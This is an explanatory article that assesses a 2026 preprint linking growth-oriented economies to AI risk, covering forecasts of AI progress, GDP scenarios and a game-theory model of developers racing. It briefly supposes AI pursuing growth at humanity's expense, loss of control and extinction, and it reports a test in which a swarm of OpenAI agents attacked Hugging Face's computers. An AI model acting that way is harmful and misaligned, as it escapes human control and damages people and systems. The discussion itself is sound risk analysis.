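# “The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence”: the 2026 study on economic growth and AI risk

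## What does the study say, and how does its argument run?

The "economic alignment problem" is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it does not. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is likely to be more dangerous if it is developed in a growth-oriented economy, meaning one whose institutions and policies treat rising output as a goal. The dangers they consider are harm to society, harm to the environment and, at the extreme, human extinction. They also argue that post-growth economics, a family of views that would replace growth as a goal in rich countries, offers ways to reduce these dangers. Most macroeconomic models of AI deal with the automation of work, whereas O'Neill and his co-authors ask how an economy's goals affect the AI developed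 in it.

### Authors, versions and press coverage

The five authors are Daniel O'Neill, Stefano Vrizzi, Noemi Luna Carmeno, Felix Creutzig and Jefim Vogel, who work at institutions in Spain, the United Kingdom and Germany. O'Neill is an ecological economist at the University of Barcelona. He and Federico Demaria coordinate MAPS, the EU project that funded the research. MAPS starts from the position that rich countries "must move beyond GDP growth as a policy goal", in the words of the University of Barcelona's *Call for Applications* for a research post. The study therefore belongs to the post-growth school. This doesn't count against its reasoning, but it does mean that the authors are applying an existing programme to a new subject.

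O'Neill and colleagues posted the paper on 25 February 2026 on arXiv, a public server where researchers share work before a journal has reviewed it, and revised it in April. They made the abstract's claim stronger, changing advanced AI "may require a new economics" to "requires new economic theories and models". They also changed "growth-based system" to "growth-oriented economic system", which shifts the emphasis from whether an economy grows to whether growth is its goal.

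No journal version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In May, the study was not on the MAPS publication list in *Models, Assessment, and Policies for Sustainability*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. A related paper by O'Neill and Creutzig, on a "strong sustainability" approach to AI, was in press at *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and readers could easily confuse the two. Two days after the study's preprint went up, Devdiscourse's *Capitalist incentives could push AI toward catastrophic outcomes* (2026) prematurely described it as "published as a major research paper".

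### The ideas the study joins

In AI research, the alignment problem is how to make AI systems act as people intend and value, without causing unintended harm. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems towards a measure of success instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and a system may find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. The stakes are higher for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers think misaligned AGI would pose an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

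The economic half of the argument concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Economic growth is a rise in GDP after adjusting for inflation. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review that O'Neill co-wrote, describes the central idea of post-growth as replacing the goal of raising GDP with the goal of improving wellbeing within planetary boundaries. These boundaries are nine estimated limits on human pressure on the Earth system.

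Post-growth covers several schools, which disagree about whether their aims can be achieved within capitalism. Steady-state economics would hold a society's use of resources at a low, stable level. Doughnut economics, which the economist Kate Raworth devised, sets a social minimum that everyone should reach and an environmental maximum that nobody should exceed. The wellbeing economy has similar aims. Supporters of these three generally expect to pursue them within capitalism. Degrowth scholars doubt that this is possible, because they think capitalist competition drives firms towards growth. They want a planned, democratic transformation of the economy, which they expect would probably lower GDP, although that is not their aim.

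Post-growth scholars give three reasons for dropping GDP as a goal, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

One reason is environmental. When Kallis and colleagues wrote, human pressure exceeded six of the nine planetary boundaries. They found no evidence that any economy had kept growing for long while its total use of materials fell. Several rich countries did cut their carbon emissions while growing between 2005 and 2015, even counting the emissions from producing imported goods, but Kallis and colleagues consider those cuts too slow. To stay within what they regard as a fair share of the remaining carbon budget, Britain and Sweden would have to cut emissions by 10% and 12% a year, double what the two countries had committed to. They accept that green growth is possible in theory and that past failure does not prove it impossible, so they base their case on precaution.

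Another reason is that further growth may do little for people who are already well off. The best-known evidence is the Easterlin paradox: richer people and richer countries report more happiness than poorer ones, yet over time a country's economic growth has no significant relation to growth in its happiness. Economists still dispute this, and the answer depends on which countries, years and measures of wellbeing they choose. Recessions clearly do make people less happy, which is why post-growth researchers put so much effort into studying how a society could do without growth and avoid the usual damage. The same doubt about growth applies to the promises made for AI. Growth remains one of the technology's main selling points, as *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* notes, although meeting basic needs predicts wellbeing better than income does.

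The remaining reason is that rich countries may not be able to keep growing anyway. Many have grown slowly by historical standards, and a society whose jobs and public services depend on growth is in trouble when growth stops. AI calls this reason into question more than the other two. O'Neill and colleagues consider some futures in which world output rises by 18% or even 30% a year. If anything like that happened, slow growth would no longer be a reason to plan for living without growth, and the case for doing so would depend far more on the environmental reason.

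### The argument, step by step

The argument runs through five steps.

1. AI is advancing fast. Computing power, investment and the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete have all been growing exponentially.
2. The economy that builds AI rewards growth, profit and speed. A few large technology companies are racing one another for profits, data and dominance of the market.
3. AI will reflect those aims. Companies will build what pays, and a superintelligent system trained on "the idea of endless growth, rather than the idea of enough" might pursue growth at humanity's expense.
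4. Social, environmental and existential harm will follow.
5. A post-growth economy would lower the risk. It would direct technology towards what is socially and environmentally useful, aim for sufficiency, calm the race between companies and share the gains.

Step 4 consists of the problem's five facets. The first is the race to accelerate AI, which could lead to a loss of control. The second is pressure on the environment, made worse by the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency prompts extra use that cancels some or all of the expected saving. Third, AI could replace human labour and widen inequality. Fourth, it could deepen the imbalance between the countries that supply minerals and cheap data work and those where the technology companies collect the value. Fifth, it could take over work that gives people's lives meaning.

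The argument depends mostly on step 3, which makes two claims. The first, that commercial incentives shape which AI products companies build, is hardly controversial. The second, that an AI system would itself adopt the economy's pursuit of growth, is a much larger claim and needs a mechanism. Developers train models on text, human ratings and success at particular tasks, and no major developer is known to use GDP as the reward. O'Neill and colleagues rely on a thought experiment here. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI told to bring humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. They may be right, but this only compares two instructions that someone might give an AI. It does not show that a growth-oriented economy would lead anyone to give the second.

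Steps 1 and 5 are also in tension. The authors warn that AGI is coming and that change will be faster than people expect. Rebuilding an economy around different goals is slow, and Kallis and colleagues list the politics of such a transition among their field's unanswered questions. The sooner AGI arrives, the less a post-growth economy can influence how people develop it. The authors' answer, in effect, is to propose separate policies that governments could adopt without waiting for the whole transformation.

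The study lists those policies in a table that pairs eight challenges with remedies. To address job losses, the authors propose a job guarantee, shorter working hours, and a universal basic income or free public services. To address inequality, they propose progressive taxes and limits on income or wealth. Caps on resource use and taxes on environmental damage would counter the rebound effect. Not-for-profit or democratically owned companies would replace the current competitors in the AI race. Governments would treat AI as a global commons and develop it internationally, and citizens would have a more direct say. To counter the loss of meaning, the authors suggest measures such as helping people build identities outside paid work. For the alignment problem itself, they propose "satisficing", which means aiming to meet set thresholds instead of maximizing one thing. They also propose favoring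 tools that people use over agents that decide and act on their own.

The table includes a basic income, although elsewhere in the paper the authors prefer a job guarantee because a basic income might leave a "meaning vacuum". Much of the table also does not depend on post-growth. A government that wanted GDP to rise as fast as possible could still tax pollution, tax the rich more heavily or consult its citizens about AI. Evidence that one of these measures works would therefore do little to show whether growth was the problem.

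### What kind of study it is

The paper is a perspective piece that makes its argument mostly by drawing together other people's research. Its own quantitative work has four parts: growth curves fitted to twelve measures of AI progress and investment; five scenarios for world GDP per person up to 2100, which the authors built from other writers' forecasts; a new regression relating job satisfaction to exposure to automation across 417 occupations; and a Doughnut diagram that compares the world in 2022 with a hypothetical future with AI.

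None of this tests the central causal claim, that a growth-oriented economy makes AI more dangerous. The fitted curves show how quickly AI has advanced but not why. The GDP scenarios vary the path of AI but not the economic system. The regression concerns which jobs AI could affect, and the diagram illustrates a way of displaying results that nobody has yet obtained. A real test would need to compare, for example, developers with different owners or countries that pursue growth to different degrees, while holding the strength of competition constant. A simulation could also help. The authors name two existing ecological models of the economy, EUROGREEN and COMPASS, that researchers could use to assess AI scenarios, but they present no such simulation.

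### Growth, capitalism, profit and competition

Anyone running such a test would first have to decide which cause to test. In one sentence near the end of the paper, the authors blame growth, the profit motive and an arms race between companies, and elsewhere they blame capitalism. These four often occur together, but each can exist without at least one of the others.

| Term | Meaning | An example of it without another |
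|---|---|---|
| Growth | GDP rises, or a government tries to make it rise | Without capitalism: the Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s under state ownership and central planning |
| Capitalism | Private owners hold most productive assets, hire workers and sell in markets | Without growth: Italy's real GDP per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000 |
| Profit-seeking | An organisation tries to earn more than it spends, for the benefit of its owners | Without competition: a private water company in England has a regional monopoly |
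| Competition | Rivals try to get ahead of each other, and each loses ground by holding back | Without profit-seeking: the American and Soviet governments raced to the Moon |

The press coverage shows how easily one of these turns into another. The Devdiscourse headline blamed "capitalist incentives", though neither version of the study's abstract mentions capitalism or profit. The theme does appear in the body of the paper, where the authors say that AI development must be separated from the profit motive and that AGI is more likely to bring massive inequality under capitalism. Still, someone who read only the headline would expect a case against private ownership, rather than the case against GDP targets that the abstract suggests.

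Other writers have made similar arguments but blame different causes. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo of the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy blames the pursuit of growth as an end in itself. Yet he says companies are racing towards AGI because of the returns from replacing human workers and a geopolitical arms race, which are matters of profit and competition. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry blames capitalism, in which he includes corporate profit, competition between national economies and "abstract efficiency". His main evidence is a blog post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described letting AI improve itself as "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". But that statement is about keeping up with rivals, and a state laboratory with no shareholders could have made it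 too.

Competition can also cause the damage without a growth target. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers and citizens. As AI becomes the more competitive option, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose out to those who don't. The paper mentions institutions' incentives for growth, but the process is hard to stop because those who resist it are replaced. This would also happen among governments, or among firms in an economy that had stopped growing.

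The right remedy depends on the cause. If GDP targets are to blame, governments should drop them; if profit is, the developers need different owners; if competition is, the rivals need an agreement that binds all of them, including states. In their table, O'Neill and colleagues propose democratic ownership and not-for-profit business models as remedies for the arms race between companies, but these would weaken the profit motive and leave the rivalry in place. Their proposal for a joint international institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would act on rivalry directly. But the table lists international development of AI as a remedy for the imbalance of power between countries, not for the arms race.

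## How fast is AI advancing, and how much could it raise economic growth?

The study's call for urgent action depends on how fast AI is advancing and how much it could raise economic growth. O'Neill and colleagues fit growth curves to twelve measures of AI progress and investment, then draw five paths that world output might follow as AI improves.

### Fitting the curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The graph of its logarithm is then a straight line, which is easy to fit. For each measure, O'Neill and his co-authors took natural logarithms and used ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a line through scattered points, to find the best line of the form

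ln y = a + bt

where y is the measure, t is time and b is the slope. The measure has doubled once bt has risen by ln 2, or about 0.693, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has a slope of about 0.131 a month. Dividing 0.693 by 0.131 gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

Seven of the twelve results appear below.

| Measure | Doubling time in months (95% confidence interval) | Data points |
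|---|---|---|
| Smallest model able to score over 60% on a broad knowledge test (time to halve) | 3.3 (2.5–5.1) | 5 |
| Training compute of leading models | 5.3 (5.1–5.5) | 47 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% success | 6.8 (6.0–7.8) | 32 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 (7.9–20.1) | 6 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 (18.6–29.2) | 12 |
| Private investment in all AI | 27.1 (23.0–32.9) | 12 |
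| AI patents | 30.4 (26.7–35.3) | 14 |

"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" compares its twelve measures of AI growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nine of the twelve grew faster than that, although for two of the nine the confidence interval for the doubling time includes 24 months. Total private investment in AI grew more slowly than Moore's law.

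"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" rounds the doubling time for task length to seven months. At that rate, task length doubles 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 times a year, which multiplies it by about 3.3. Over six years it doubles 72 ÷ 7 = 10.3 times, which multiplies it by about 1,250. The arithmetic behind the paper's statement that AI will be "over 1000 times as capable" within six years is therefore correct, but the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The ends of the paper's confidence interval, 6.0 and 7.8 months, give multiples of about 4,100 and 600.

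### How the authors chose the curves

The fits look good partly because the study excluded poor ones. It started with 298 data series from Stanford University's *AI Index* and two research groups, Epoch AI and METR. It kept the 158 series for which the line explained at least half of the variation in the data, the doubling time was positive, and the confidence interval was positive and reasonably narrow. It then dropped some of the less certain Epoch AI estimates and selected a "representative set" of 12, without explaining what made it representative.

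A measure that stayed flat, fell or fluctuated erratically would have failed these tests, so the twelve curves show that some aspects of AI have grown exponentially, but not how common such growth is. The other 140 series were not necessarily stagnant, because many of the 298 are the same measure split by country or sector, or cut to different years.

The growth rate also depends on which investment is counted. Investment in generative AI doubled every 11 months, while investment in AI as a whole doubled every 27 months. A new category that starts from almost nothing will usually grow faster than the industry it belongs to, so the generative AI figure alone would exaggerate how quickly investment in AI was growing.

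The fastest result, for the smallest model that can pass the knowledge test, comes from just five data points over two years. Because model size is shrinking, the method as described would produce a negative doubling time. "The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" must have reversed the series or dropped the minus sign, but its supplement doesn't mention this step.

Even a close fit to past data reveals little about the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) criticizes METR for treating a fit that explained 98% of the variation as strong evidence of exponential growth. The early part of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens, can look exponential too. METR accepts this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of measurements, but replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown and that an exponential fitted the data up to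 March 2025 much better than a straight line.

### Why task length is not capability

The capability curve uses METR's data, so its meaning depends on what METR measured. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model they then fitted a curve for the probability of success:

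p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may finish them much faster.

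O'Neill and colleagues use the 80% horizon, which is stricter and therefore shorter than the 50% horizon. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the two are about two doublings apart, so if AI can complete a task 50% of the time now, it should be able to complete it 80% of the time about 14 months later.

Handling tasks 1,000 times longer does not make a model 1,000 times as capable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. A thousand times that is about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of office work. An employee who can work alone on a two-week project is far more useful than one who needs new instructions every four minutes, but nobody would know how to show that the first is exactly 1,000 times as capable.

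A tenfold increase in task length is also not always the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

O'Neill and colleagues' paper includes two measures of AI progress that give very different results. They project that AI in 2030 will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 about 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But they also cite a framework that scores AI against human abilities in ten areas of thinking. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, which would make GPT-5 about twice as capable on that scale.

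METR's tasks are also narrow. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not carry over to real work, but they do so after presenting the multiples of 1,000 and 5,000, and they don't adjust either figure.

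### The pace in late 2026

AI has progressed faster on METR's kind of task than the study's curve implies. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast looked too cautious.

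The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

The most important new evidence is about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times, on an index combining many benchmarks. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

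That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, though at 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, there would be hardly any acceleration to compound.

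Evidence from everyday research work is more mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More detailed figures it published in November showed that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models.

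Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with the task lengths that METR's trend would imply. For September, an extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its own work. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks. Real requests may also include some that no one could fulfil, which would make an 80% success rate hard to reach however good the AI was. But a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat METR's curve as a forecast of ordinary work.

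METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

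The supply of chips may also limit the pace. O'Neill and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.3 months, which is 4.8-fold growth a year. Their supplement reports that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips doubled every 9.8 months between 2019 and 2024, which is only about 2.3-fold growth a year. If both trends continued, the largest training runs would have to last longer or use an ever larger share of the world's chips.

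### When researchers expect AGI

O'Neill and colleagues rely mainly on surveys to estimate when AGI will arrive. The most important is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

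O'Neill and colleagues quote the 2047 date but omit a much later one from the same survey. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116, nearly 70 years later, even though the two questions mean almost the same thing. Wording also affected the answers to the question behind the 2047 date. Researchers who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance gave dates about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Because the answers depend so much on wording, the survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how close AGI is.

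The study also reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. This is accurate, but it is the lowest of four results and comes from a general question about whether advanced AI would be good or bad in the long run. On the other three questions, which were directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If anything, the study understates the researchers' concern. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

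Expectations of AGI within a few decades long predate ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2050.

The median forecast on the platform Metaculus for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues. Naam notes that recent updates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point to a "singularity", or runaway technological change, fairly soon. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to move their forecasts earlier again. Because these latest revisions rest on METR's finding, they don't independently support it.

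### Five paths for world output

O'Neill and colleagues turn these disagreements into five scenarios for world GDP per person. They start from a long-term trend of 2.07% growth a year, which they calculated from data for 1950–2024, and then adjust the rate to match predictions from five other works. The multiples below follow from their growth rates.

| Scenario and source | Assumed growth per year | GDP per person in 2050, as a multiple of 2025 |
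|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 1.7 |
| Modest growth (Daron Acemoglu, economist) | 2.19% | 1.7 |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs, investment bank) | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 |
| Baseline AGI (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, economists) | Rises steadily to 18% by 2045, then stays there | 15 |
| Intelligence explosion (Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI) | 15% in 2027, then 30% | 490 |
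| Human extinction (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers) | As baseline AGI until 2030 | None |

Most of the gap comes from whether AI can replace human workers completely. In standard growth theory, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of people to work with them is limited. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, this limit disappears. Output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the output from each unit of machinery, and δ is the rate at which machinery wears out. Korinek and Suh's 18% applies to an economy after this change, when labour and machines are perfect substitutes. Aschenbrenner adds automated research, which would keep raising A.

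The low estimates, from Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs, are of how much existing or similar AI might add to output over a decade, given that firms are slow to adopt new technology. O'Neill and colleagues point out that these estimates consider only models about as capable as GPT-4. They therefore can't refute the high estimates, which are about a different question.

The multiple also depends on when the explosion begins and how long it lasts. The figure of 490 comes from one year of growth at 2.07%, one at 15% and 23 at 30% (1.0207 × 1.15 × 1.3²³). If the same explosion began ten years later, the multiple in 2050 would be about 44. Aschenbrenner wrote that growth "could" reach 30%, but O'Neill and colleagues extended that rate for 23 years, with no shortage of energy, materials or customers to slow it. An increase on that scale could also be disastrous for the environment, which is one of their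 main reasons for fearing success as well as failure.

The lowest-growth scenarios also involve some guesswork. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years of the American economy, but O'Neill and colleagues apply it to the whole world and continue it indefinitely. They end Goldman Sachs's boost after ten years. If the projections were extended, "modest growth" would overtake "widespread adoption" in the early 2080s.

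In the extinction scenario, GDP follows the same path as in the baseline AGI scenario until 2030, with annual growth rising above 5%, so anyone watching only GDP would have no warning of the disaster.

Failed alignment might also slow growth, since companies have little reason to deploy AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that this probably won't prevent explosive growth. The growth scenarios don't show whether AI would be safe, because an economy could grow very fast with AI that was reliable enough to make money but still dangerous.

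Institutions may be a stronger constraint. O'Neill and colleagues cite the economist Thorstein Veblen, who observed more than a century ago that technology changes faster than institutions. They treat this lag as a danger, but it could also delay AI's effect on GDP, even if METR is right about the pace at Anthropic. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, whereas a hospital or a court has to change its rules, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. AI capabilities could therefore improve rapidly for years while GDP stayed close to its old trend.

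### Does the speed of AI point to a cause?

The evidence on how fast AI is advancing supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that governments should prepare soon. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, but a serious chance that it arrives within a few years justifies preparing now, even if it will probably take longer.

It gives much less support to the study's diagnosis. Governments had been pursuing GDP growth for decades before 2010, when the study's training compute data begin. A goal that stayed much the same can't by itself explain why AI took off when it did.

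Money is the most plausible link between the pursuit of growth and the speed of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. The answers varied widely, but respondents thought all five, including funding, had contributed substantially. Investors supplied much of that funding in the hope of profit. But a government that wanted military superiority could also pay for chips and researchers. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, AI could also speed up AI research in a state laboratory.

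One episode from 2026 suggests that AI companies are under pressure to move faster than their leaders think wise. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was then gathering evidence that Anthropic itself was speeding up. Fear of falling behind rivals could explain the acceleration, and so could the returns that investors expected from a company about to sell shares to the public, but we can't distinguish these explanations using the growth curves.

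## Does competition for profit make AI developers take greater risks?

An AI company that spends two extra months testing a model gives its rivals two months to overtake it. O'Neill and colleagues address this problem in one sentence, saying that the incentives behind AI development (competition, profit and speed) are "misaligned with safety, ethics, and sustainability". They do not explain how this works, but game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers an explanation.

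### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When it is high, skill mostly decides the race. When it is low, a team can win by cutting corners.
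- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

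Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general formula is

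s = µ ÷ (en)

as long as µ is smaller than en. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety.

Each team is as likely to win as if both had stayed perfectly safe, but together they have created a 50% chance of disaster, which reduces the expected value of the race to each from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would be better off if a rule bound them both, but neither gains by following such a rule alone.

The formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

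| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity always increases the danger. Extra teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own skill level and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With the relative importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

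Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none when a rival is close behind. In 2013 they thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, which brings them closer to the more dangerous case of full knowledge. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy, though, because it also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

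In the model's simplified race, there is a single finishing line, safety never helps a team win, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies compete over one product after another and can learn from accidents along the way. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No company had won the race by then, and the attack helped persuade the head of a rival company that the industry should slow down.

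### Prizes other than profit

Money and GDP do not appear anywhere in these equations. Enmity depends only on how much a team values winning, compared with its other possible outcomes. Let V be the value that a team places on its own success, L the value it places on a rival's success and D the value it places on a disaster. Rescaling these to fit the model gives

e = (V − L) ÷ (V − D)

If V is 10, L is 0 and D is −10, then enmity is 0.5 and two teams in the situation above choose complete safety. If the prize, V, triples to 30, enmity rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster becomes 33%. The result is the same whether the prize is profit, military power or scientific fame.

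Economic growth could still matter indirectly, by increasing the profits developers can compete for. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic spoke of a potential market worth $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public. That is about the size of the American economy. The prospect of such a market gives developers a strong reason to hurry, and would do so even if governments dropped their GDP targets.

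The formula also makes it hard to explain why developers who say that AI might kill everyone still race to build it. If D is −1,000 and V is 30, enmity is only 0.03, and nobody should race. Such developers must think a disaster is unlikely, consider a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster, or expect their rivals to be more reckless than they are. The last of these is close to the reasoning that AI companies give in public, but the model can't represent it because in its simplest version every team chooses the same level of safety.

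### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The clearest case of a company loosening a safety commitment because of its rivals came on 24 February 2026, the day before O'Neill and his co-authors posted their study. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise. The company cited a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

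The new policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will try to follow the stricter list if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. In the race model, too, each team would accept strict safety measures if the others were bound by them.

But rivalry was only part of the explanation. In the announcement that accompanied the policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company to provide alone. It had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless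 ones take over, had "not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise partly because of a race that it expected to get worse.

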